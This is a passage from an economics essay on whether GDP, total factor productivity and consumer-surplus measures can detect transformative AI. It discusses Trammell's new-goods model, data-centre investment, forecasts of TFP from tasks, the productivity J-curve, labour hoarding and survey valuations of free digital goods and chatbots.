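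His 2026 essay presents a model in which a technological upheaval produces no burst of growth. New goods keep arriving, and each becomes cheaper at an accelerating rate until, on its own date, it is free and people can have unlimited amounts of it. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* have reached this stage. By the time a good is free, nobody spends anything on it, so it has no weight in GDP. Readers spend their money on new books instead.

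In this model the fastest-growing goods always have the smallest shares of spending, and for every good that still has a price, the faster growth and the smaller share exactly offset each other. GDP therefore grows at a constant rate of 400 per cent per unit of time, where the unit is arbitrary. If the unit is a century, GDP grows by 4 per cent a year indefinitely, while one product after another becomes unlimited. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest economies has been so steady.

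### Baumol's effect and Riedel's reply

The string quartet example comes from a much older argument by the economist William Baumol. He observed that playing a quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories produce far more per worker. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) explains that Baumol and his co-authors studied what happens when productivity grows at different rates in different parts of the economy. Industries with stagnant productivity become relatively expensive, take up more of people's spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

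People often apply this to AI. If machines do almost everything but some services still need a person, those services could hold growth back. Estimating how much would require calibrated models. A common objection is that no service that only people can provide seems important enough to have this effect. The objection doesn't apply to Trammell's argument, which doesn't depend on such a service. Even if machines did all the work, they might make new products whose output grew slowly, and spending might shift to those products.

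Riedel thinks this is still Baumol's effect. In his version of the example, both goods have been available all along, and productivity grows faster for good 1. At first people want only good 1. Once they have enough of it, they start buying good 2 too, and GDP growth begins to fall towards good 2's slower rate. The slowdown comes entirely from people's tastes, without any invention or automation, and a sudden rise in productivity would only make it happen sooner. Riedel therefore sees little reason to expect AI to interact with tastes differently from earlier technologies, and considers past growth a reasonable guide.

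Trammell accepted much of this. He agreed that the effect is basically Baumol's, and he added "new goods" to the title of his post to make clear that automation alone doesn't produce it. But he thinks it would be no coincidence if new tastes and AI arrived together, since the technology that automates today's production may also make possible products that would otherwise never have existed. Riedel struggles to think of a product that people could never have made without full automation.

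They disagree less about GDP than about whether AI will change what people buy as well as how much they can buy. Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone slowed growth by more than automation raised it, and noted that new goods could just as well raise growth if their output grew faster than average. His examples therefore show that slow GDP growth is possible during a technological upheaval, but not that it is the most likely result.

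### What GDP does track

These problems matter little for most uses of GDP. City Journal lists the usual uses as spotting recessions, seeing how much better off people are than their parents were, and comparing countries. The free-market Cato Institute calls GDP one of the most reliable indicators of human well-being, because it rises and falls with many things that people value but don't buy.

Trammell agrees that someone about to be dropped into a random country, or into a random year or century of a given country's history, should nearly always hope for a high GDP. But he denies that GDP is a good way to choose between possible futures. If someone could phone from 2046 to report which of two futures had come about, he thinks people should often hope for the one with slower growth.

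He shows that the usual evidence for GDP can't settle this. In his example, food output grows by 5 per cent a year, string quartets by 2.5 per cent and haircuts by 1.7 per cent, and the output of each new good grows more slowly than that of the last. The more goods people invent, the better off they are and the more slowly GDP grows. Richer countries can still afford more of everything, recessions still hurt, and each century is still more prosperous than the one before. GDP would therefore pass all the usual tests and still rank the possible futures in the wrong order.

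A threshold for transformation must distinguish between possible futures, so this criticism applies to it, but more strongly to low growth than to high growth. Even in Trammell's examples, an economy grows by 30 per cent a year only if people are getting much more of what they spend money on, which would be hard to overlook. Growth of 2 per cent is much weaker evidence that nothing has happened, because it could mean either that technology has stalled or that people have moved on to new goods.

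GDP's bias towards goods that technology has not revolutionised can also be useful. As Wentworth points out, growth should be faster when every major industry is improving than when only information technology is. Builders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gained standard lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing, but they now build most new American houses with much the same methods as they did decades ago. Anyone who thinks a transformation must reach housing and food as well as information technology has a reason to keep GDP as a test of how widely progress has spread. Trammell similarly concedes that if people's spending is a rough guide to what they pay attention to, real GDP growth may not be a bad indicator of how fast the world feels as if it is changing.

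### A median of ten times present growth

Trammell's own forecast shows how much these doubts matter to someone who takes powerful AI seriously. He starts with an economy in which robots make everything, including more robots. If each robot can build *A* robots a year, and the economy devotes a share *s* of its output to building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of *s* × *A*. To gauge how large *A* could be, he compares a robot to an octopus, which can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year. He sees no reason why robots with a long supply chain could not eventually do better.

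If the economy devoted a fifth of its output to new robots, that rate of reproduction would imply growth of 5 million per cent a year, more than a million times the present rate. Trammell calls a figure this large a natural central case, provided that machines do everything and people's tastes don't prevent it. Given full automation, he sees a 50 per cent chance that growth peaks at between 10 times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25 per cent chance that it peaks lower.

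He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds growth back before it has risen tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Together the two possibilities give:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

So Trammell's median forecast is that growth peaks at ten times its current rate, which for the world economy is about 30 per cent a year, the same as Cotra's threshold. He thinks full automation will probably happen, but gives only even odds that growth will ever exceed this level. He admits that he is better at generating ideas than at weighing them, and the exact fractions are not very reliable. The width of his range is more informative, because it reflects how little anyone knows about what people would want if they were a thousand times richer.

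An absurd policy could also remove some of these bottlenecks. If spending on beaches and artefacts were all that held GDP growth down, a government could make growth explosive by banning beach rentals and artefact sales. The fast-growing goods would again make up nearly all of GDP, even though people would be worse off.

### Growth from building data centres

The opposite error is also possible, because building data centres raises GDP before AI has changed much about how people work or live.

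Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that made this effect look enormous. In the first half of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Furman warned that the economy would still have grown without the boom, with interest rates and electricity prices probably lower. He guessed very roughly that other industries might have made up half of AI's contribution. More recently, Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* credited AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent that the economy grew over three quarters.

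Such figures can mislead because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP is consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When an American company buys a million-dollar server from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by a million dollars, so US GDP does not change.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how much extra spending on data centres and their equipment added to US production after subtracting imports. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare actual events with a scenario in which this spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumed that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, based on shares of about 90 per cent for computers and 10 per cent for construction. That leaves domestic production worth about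 a third of one per cent of GDP.

| Simulated effect by the third quarter of 2026 | Real GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their equipment | 0.3% higher | 0.1 points lower |
| Data centres plus the rise in AI share prices | 0.6% higher | 0.3 points lower |

In this model, the stock market matters about as much as the buildings, because people spend more when they feel richer. Higher interest rates offset some of the gain. The economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand from AI partly displaced other activity. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent after adjusting for costs.

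These estimates come from a single model. Furman notes in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its assumptions can understate them. But trade data suggest that the import share may be higher than 75 per cent, which would make the effect smaller. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

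The boom began in mid-2024, so even the larger estimate adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That is far too little to push the United States past any of the growth thresholds. In Furman's model, the buildout alone would raise GDP by only 0.7 per cent by the end of 2028 if data-centre spending keeps rising by half a per cent of GDP a year. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

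Servers that add nothing to US GDP when an American company imports them count in full as exports for the countries that make them. A small country with many chip factories could therefore reach a growth threshold by selling hardware, before AI had much effect on how its own people worked or lived.

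## Total factor productivity and AI's measured effect so far

TFP growth excludes the gains from extra equipment and labour, so it is the closest official statistic to a measure of better technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count AI as transformative only if TFP growth at least triples.

### The formula and what it leaves over

The calculation is:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

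Here α is capital's share of income, and labour receives the rest. Income shares serve as weights because firms in a competitive market pay roughly what each input adds to output.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official series. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives output growth of 2.6 per cent for 2025 in private business outside farming. Capital grew by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent, and the combined figure for the two implies that capital's share was about 0.38. So:

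2.6 − (0.38 × 2.7) − (0.62 × 1.1) = 0.9

BLS uses unrounded numbers and calculates total factor productivity growth of 0.8 per cent, down from 1.5 per cent in 2024. The exact weights on capital and labour hardly matter here, since growth would still be 0.7 per cent if capital earned half of all income.

Hours grew by only 0.4 per cent in 2025. The rest of the growth in labour came from a more skilled workforce, which BLS estimates from workers' age, education and sex. If AI helps less experienced workers perform better, BLS's method would count the improvement in TFP, because using AI doesn't change a worker's age, education or sex. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, suggests instead that the improvement could raise measured labour quality.

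TFP growth would also reflect many things besides AI. Any error in measured output growth passes directly into TFP growth, including errors in price indices and in the measured output of services, where AI is used a lot.

Changes in how hard firms work their people and machines also affect TFP. A factory that adds a night shift gets more from the same machines, and call-centre staff who skip their breaks handle more calls per paid hour. The formula counts both as better technology. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate the effect of these changes in utilisation and subtract it. The table gives annual rates from the bank's *Total Factor Productivity* series, as updated in August 2026.

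| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
| Change in utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
| TFP after adjustment | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

The adjusted series is more useful over several years than over a few quarters. Nobody can observe effort directly, and the bank warns that its quarterly data don't allow for every correction economists would like to make. Technology did not get 2 per cent worse in the spring of 2026, for example, even though the series fell by that much.

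### Forecasting TFP from tasks

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on TFP by adding up the savings it makes on individual tasks. Suppose AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 20 per cent, and those tasks account for 10 per cent of an economy's costs. The economy can then produce the same output with 2 per cent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 2 per cent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

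Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel both used a formula of this kind in 2024, but their answers differ tenfold. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
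| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product of the four) | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first two rows together give the share of tasks affected, which is 4.6 per cent for Acemoglu and 30 per cent for Aghion and Bunel. The fourth row is included because the saving applies to labour costs, which are only part of total costs.

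No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Replacing Acemoglu's first input with Aghion and Bunel's raises his estimate from 0.07 to 0.20 points a year. Replacing the second as well raises it to 0.43, and replacing all three raises it to 0.64. Aghion and Bunel's own result is just as sensitive to its inputs. If the others stay the same, an average cost saving of 30 per cent gives about 0.5 points a year, and one of 75 per cent gives about 1.3.

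Later evidence hasn't settled which inputs are right. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite a warning that estimates of which tasks AI could affect depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions. They also show that adoption surveys vary widely. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms used AI in March 2026. A few months earlier, the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88 per cent, from a sample that included many large corporations. In a Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI at work, but 13 per cent used it daily.

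Frey argues that the time people spend checking AI's work reduces the cost saving, and he calls this the "verification tax". He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support staff about 14 per cent more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer when they used AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, and Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete much longer software tasks, so it is probably weak evidence about savings in programming now. Frey's argument still applies in fields such as law and medicine, where a plausible mistake is expensive and somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

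Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors applied a similar formula in 2026 to three scenarios for the years to 2030. By the MIT Stone Center's calculation, AI adds 0.12 points a year to TFP growth in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. US TFP has grown by about 1 per cent a year in the long run, so only the extreme scenario reaches Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 3 per cent threshold, and only narrowly. Aghion and Bunel's estimate would bring TFP growth to about 1.7 per cent.

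To add two points a year for ten years, AI would have to affect far more work than either 2024 forecast assumes. With Aghion and Bunel's labour share, reaching that threshold would require something like 80 per cent of GDP to be in tasks that AI could affect, 80 per cent of those tasks to be worth automating, and the average saving to be 55 per cent.

However, the formula counts only what AI saves on tasks that people already do. Baily and colleagues distinguish innovations of this kind, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them, from inventions that make research more efficient and can raise growth for much longer. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in the second group. If it does, the formula's long-run estimates will be too low, whichever inputs a forecaster chooses.

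### The J-curve and how to test it

Even a correct forecast of the true gain might not match the statistics for many years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity J-curve, discussed earlier in relation to computers, predicts that measured TFP growth will understate true growth while firms reorganise around a new technology and overstate it afterwards.

Suppose a company has a fixed staff and could sell 100 units of output a year. For five years it diverts 4 units' worth of effort to retraining staff and redesigning its work. Each unit of that effort then yields an extra 0.15 units of output every year.

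| Year | Effort diverted | Extra output from earlier effort | Measured output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 96.6 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 4.7% |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 0% |

The dip in year 1 and the jump in year 6 both occur because the statistics leave out the company's investment in better organisation. The company earned a return on that investment, as it would have on a machine, but it never became more efficient in the economist's sense.

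In the second half of the curve, if many firms finished reorganising at about the same time, measured TFP growth could triple for a year or two and meet the threshold without technology having improved any faster.

Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, says the first phase of the curve lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies, and that the cumulative error reached double-digit percentages. He concludes that even if measured growth stays slow while firms adopt AI widely, that would not show that AI is having no effect.

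That makes the J-curve hard to refute, because it could explain both slow growth while firms are investing and fast growth once the investment pays off. But it can be tested. In the example, measured growth falls below true growth only in year 1, when the diverted effort increases, and not while it stays at 4 units. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year for a decade, unmeasured investment would have to keep rising until it took up at least 10 per cent of output, equivalent to one worker in ten doing nothing but retraining and reorganisation. Surveys of how employees spend their time could detect an increase that large. If they found no large increase, the J-curve could not explain a large shortfall.

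Researchers could also follow firms that adopted AI early. The J-curve implies that their measured productivity will dip and then overtake that of similar firms. If it doesn't overtake them by a date everyone agreed on beforehand, the explanation fails for those firms. Without an agreed date, defenders of the J-curve could always say that the gains will take a few more years to appear.

### Brynjolfsson's 2.7 per cent

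*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's February 2026 estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson said the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it.

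He was reacting to new employment figures, which lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output seemed to have grown well with hardly any extra workers, and forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 per cent.

Later revisions partly supported Brynjolfsson. In March, BLS lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, which raised measured productivity. But fourth-quarter GDP growth turned out to be only 0.2 per cent. Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*, puts revised growth in output per hour at 2.1 per cent for 2025, down from 3.0 per cent in 2024. On those figures, productivity growth slowed in the year that Brynjolfsson thought the harvest had begun.

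Productivity in the United States is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but economists disagree about how much of the increase in growth AI explains. In its latest release, dated 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter itself, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020.

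### How much of the acceleration is AI?

The acceleration seems to have begun too early for AI to have started it. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. He notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates. But he thinks AI could be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Carollo and colleagues say AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, but they expect it to become large and persistent.

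Much of the faster growth in output per hour comes from factors other than TFP. Li (2026) reports in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. Extra capital and more intense use of people and machines contributed 1.3 percentage points of that. TFP contributed 0.7 points, slightly more than the 0.5 it contributed from 2005 to 2022 and far less than the 2 points it contributed from 1996 to 2004. Sytsma compares the period since 2023 with the 2010s and finds that capital's contribution increased the most.

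AI may still have played a large role, because some of the extra capital consists of AI equipment and software. But so far its contribution appears to have come more from this investment than from gains in efficiency, and the threshold counts only efficiency gains.

Frey reaches a harsher conclusion from the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series, which he says grew by 0.2 per cent over 2025. He calls this labour productivity growth, but the adjusted series measures TFP, and output per hour grew much faster. Later readings were lower still, at 0.07 per cent for the year to the first quarter of 2026 and −0.42 per cent for the year to the second. The last figure predates an upward revision to second-quarter GDP, which would raise it by about 0.2 points and leave it slightly negative. That is hard to reconcile with a harvest of AI productivity gains that began in 2025.

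If AI were responsible for the acceleration, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth since before the pandemic with how widely its firms had adopted AI by 2025. He found a positive relationship, weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because it improved a great deal with little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that doing so puts him on "thin statistical ice".

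In a similar comparison, Li found that professional services contributed more than before the pandemic, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods, and because a sector's contribution to the national figure depends on its size as well as its growth, so a small sector can improve quickly and barely move the total.

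### Labour hoarding

The most developed rival to the AI explanation is the end of labour hoarding. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover and didn't want to hire again. Idle workers count fully as labour in the productivity figures but produce little. As firms let them go, or stop replacing those who leave, hours fall relative to output and productivity rises without any new technology.

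Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this accounts for most of the pickup. Output growth barely changed from 2013–2019, while annual growth in labour was about 1.3 percentage points lower. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent to about 5 per cent. Luck finds a closer match in the recovery after the 2009 recession, when productivity rose because firms had cut so many hours.

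He then tested the two explanations against each other across industries. He used six measures of exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude. None of the six measures predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or, in data up to 2024, which had faster productivity growth. How much an industry had held on to workers through 2021 did predict the cutbacks, even when he included the AI measures in the same calculation.

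The negative result about AI is fairly persuasive for the years it covers. If AI had been strong enough by 2024 to drive national productivity, at least one of the six measures should have shown an effect. The result about labour hoarding is less secure, because an industry with unusually many workers in 2021, for whatever reason, would tend to grow more slowly afterwards as it returned to normal. Some of the relationship might therefore appear even if nobody had hoarded labour on purpose.

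Firms can also release hoarded workers only once. If Luck is right, productivity growth should fall back towards its old rate as the surplus runs out, but it has not done so more than four years after the acceleration began. In the third quarter of 2026, hours did not change and output grew quickly, which looks more like the 1990s than 2009, though one quarter is very little evidence. BLS has also published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025, so researchers can now repeat Luck's test with data from a year when firms used AI much more.

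The dispute matters for the federal budget. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, began to assume that AI will raise productivity. Luck calculates that if the recent gains disappear, the federal government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

These disagreements concern less than one percentage point of growth. Syverson calculates that a lasting rise in growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent would leave GDP per person 7 per cent higher after a decade, which would be valuable but smaller than the boost from computers between 1995 and 2004. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the increase would fall well short of every growth threshold for transformative AI.

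### How many years would settle it

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model puts the chance of a high-growth period at 57 per cent using output per hour, but only 21 per cent using TFP. Economists had similar trouble recognising the revival of the 1990s. With data only up to 1997, the same model would also have produced an uncertain result, though the revival was by then well under way.

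A threefold rise in TFP growth would be much larger than that revival, and so easier to detect. But TFP growth varies a lot from year to year. In the St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, it was 3.9 per cent in 2021, −1.1 in 2022, 1.6 in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025. The standard deviation of those five figures, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is about 1.8 percentage points. The pandemic inflated it, and the normal figure may be closer to 1 point.

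The number of years needed is roughly:

years = (2.49 × standard deviation ÷ rise in TFP growth)²

The figure 2.49 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of reporting a rise when none has happened and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one.

| Rise in annual TFP growth | Years needed in calm times (standard deviation 1) | Years needed with pandemic-era noise (standard deviation 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
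| 2 points (tripling from 1% to 3%) | 2 | 5 |
| 0.68 points (Aghion and Bunel) | 13 | 43 |
| 0.51 points (Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario) | 24 | 77 |
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | More than 1,000 | More than 4,000 |

National TFP figures can therefore reveal a transformation fairly quickly, but they can't settle Acemoglu's disagreement with Aghion and Bunel soon enough to be useful. That would take evidence on the inputs to their estimates, such as how many tasks firms automate and how much they save.

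TFP growth averaged 1.3 per cent in 2023–2025, which is already evidence that it did not triple when generative AI arrived. If the true rate had been 3 per cent, a three-year average that low would occur only about one time in twenty, even with the larger allowance for noise.

Two to five years is probably somewhat optimistic. The formula treats each year as independent, but a boom can raise TFP for several years in a row, so a series that adjusts for utilisation would be safer. The formula also assumes an agreed starting point. TFP grew by 1.3 per cent a year in 2000–2007 and by 0.6 per cent in 2007–2019, so tripling could mean 3.9 or 1.8 per cent. BLS publishes its first estimate for each year the following March. If US TFP growth rose to 3 per cent at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the official figures could confirm it in March 2029 at the earliest, or in March 2032 if the economy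 remained as volatile as it has been since the pandemic.

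## Consumer surplus and broader indices of welfare

GDP and TFP leave out what a product is worth to its users beyond its price, which is nearly all of the value of a free product. Economists normally estimate this value, called consumer surplus, from how much people buy as the price changes. Free products have no price to observe, so some economists now offer people money to go without them.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

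In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a stated sum. Each user saw only one sum, and the sums ranged from $1 to $1,000. The researchers promised to pick one respondent in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. If that person had chosen the money, the researchers would pay it at the end of the month after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

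The chance of a real payment gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who needs $40 to give up Facebook would lose out by refusing $60 or accepting $20. Each answer shows only whether a person's price is above or below the amount offered, but thousands of answers show what share of users would keep Facebook at each price. The median user needed $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap widely, so Facebook may not have lost any value between the two years. As expected, people who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money.

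The three economists also measured how much students in a European laboratory valued other services. The median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, less than €7 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. In interviews, students said they relied on WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates.

To value whole product categories, the researchers collected almost 65,000 answers from American internet users to hypothetical offers for giving up everything in a category for a year.

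| Category | Median compensation for one year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), found it hard to believe that search engines are worth over $17,000 a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the figure is high because many people need search engines for their jobs. But GDP already includes what those people produce at work, so adding the full $17,530 to GDP would count part of it twice.

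The results are also hard to reconcile. At $37.76 a month, Facebook would be worth about $450 a year, more than the $322 for all social media, including Facebook. Facebook users are not typical of all internet users, and people may respond differently to a real offer than to a hypothetical one. Still, because the method can produce a higher value for one service than for the whole category, its results are better evidence that free services matter than of how much they matter.

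### Adding free goods to GDP

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to include these values in measured growth. In outline, researchers estimate what a free or new product is worth to its users, treat that value as extra income and calculate how much it raises growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) estimate in *GDP-B* that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual US growth.

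A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A surplus from Facebook of about $500 a year was somewhat less than 1 per cent of US output per person in 2017. Facebook had existed for 13 years, so if everyone had used it, it would have added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Slides by Collis give a much larger figure of 0.63 points a year for improvements in smartphones, such as their cameras. That would raise growth of 2 per cent by almost a third.

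In a later project, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues ran experiments with real payments on nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries. They valued ten popular digital goods at more than $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of the countries' combined GDP. Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If the 6 per cent built up over 20 years, it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That is a large omission from the national accounts, but it is less than half of the 15 per cent of output that Syverson was trying to explain.

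### The surplus from chatbots

In an early estimate quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Collis put Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 at about $97 billion, compared with US revenue of roughly $7 billion for four leading suppliers.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for one of seven sums between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the average monthly value per user, then multiplied that by the number of users and by 12.

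| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The estimate has risen since March because the number of users grew, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

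A small group of people accounts for much of the total surplus. Half of users in March would have given up AI for a month for less than $12. If every user valued it at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. But 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation caps valuations at $500, so these people contribute about $60 of the $124.50 monthly average. If they had all required $1,000, the annual total would be $83 billion higher.

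Some of those refusals may come from people who rely on AI to earn a living, and others from people who gave little thought to an offer they knew was hypothetical. Almost half the respondents used AI for work, so these figures may also double-count some output already in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that any bias from hypothetical offers probably affects every survey, so the change over time is more reliable than the level. The direction of change is clear enough, since the median in a small December 2024 survey was only 52 cents.

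Even if the estimates are right, they are small compared with the thresholds for transformation. A surplus of $183 billion is about 0.6 per cent of US GDP, and its rise of $67 billion in a year would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth. The surplus would have to rise by around $2.5 trillion every year to lift growth from 2 to 10 per cent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers whether GDP might miss explosive growth because of free goods, and judges it unlikely that errors in GDP would be large enough to hide it.

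### Paying, accepting and adding up

These studies ask how much money people would accept to give something up. Asking how much they would pay to keep it usually produces a lower figure. A student with $30 left at the end of the month can't pay $50 to keep Facebook but can refuse $50 to leave it. People also dislike paying for things they are used to getting free, and some protest by naming a very low price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers say the gap between the two figures can be very large for free digital goods.

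Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the higher measure for AI because people already have access to it, and compensation is the natural way to value the loss of something people already have. That is reasonable for a study of chatbots alone, but more awkward when researchers add the result to GDP, which values everything else at prices people actually paid.

Income limits what people can pay for something but not what they can demand for giving it up. The eight medians in the table above add up to about $32,000, more than half of US output per person in 2017. A sum of medians has no strict meaning, but this one shows how quickly such valuations could exceed a country's entire output. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the amounts people said they would accept to give up various things for a year were at least ten times what they spent.

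The ranking of products is more reliable than their dollar values. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked people to choose the best and worst options from lists that mixed digital goods, other goods and cuts in income. The resulting values, which are closer to what people would pay, had a 0.91 correlation with the values from the simple offers.

Products that can replace one another cause a different error. Suppose a woman values her search engine at $50 a month. A chatbot then arrives that does most of the same things, and having both is worth $60 to her. The chatbot has added $10. If a survey asks how much she would have to be paid to give up each one while keeping the other, she will say $10 both times. The sum of her answers has fallen from $50 to $20, even though she is better off.

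The recent surveys avoid this problem among chatbots by asking about all AI tools at once, but it remains between chatbots and search engines. The overlap between those two is probably large, since more than 80 per cent of respondents used AI to look for information. Goods that people use together cause the opposite error. Someone who would want $50 to give up the maps on her phone would want at least $50 to give up the phone, so adding the two amounts counts the maps twice.

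### Products people would pay to abolish

A person may demand money to leave a social network and still wish nobody had invented it. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, who named their price for going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers later drew a sum at random and offered it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

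The researchers varied whether other people would keep their accounts. In one version, the student's classmates kept theirs. In another, the researchers also asked the other participants at the university to leave, so some presumably would. In the last version, all participants would leave at once.

| What happens to other students | Average value of TikTok to users | Average value of Instagram to users |
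|---|---|---|
| They stay | $55 | $47 |
| Some leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave | −$24 | −$6 |

A minus sign means that users would pay for the change. A standard survey would therefore value TikTok at $55 per user, even though the average user would pay $24 to have everyone, themselves included, stop using it. Adding students who didn't use TikTok raised the average amount people would pay to $43. The most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out.

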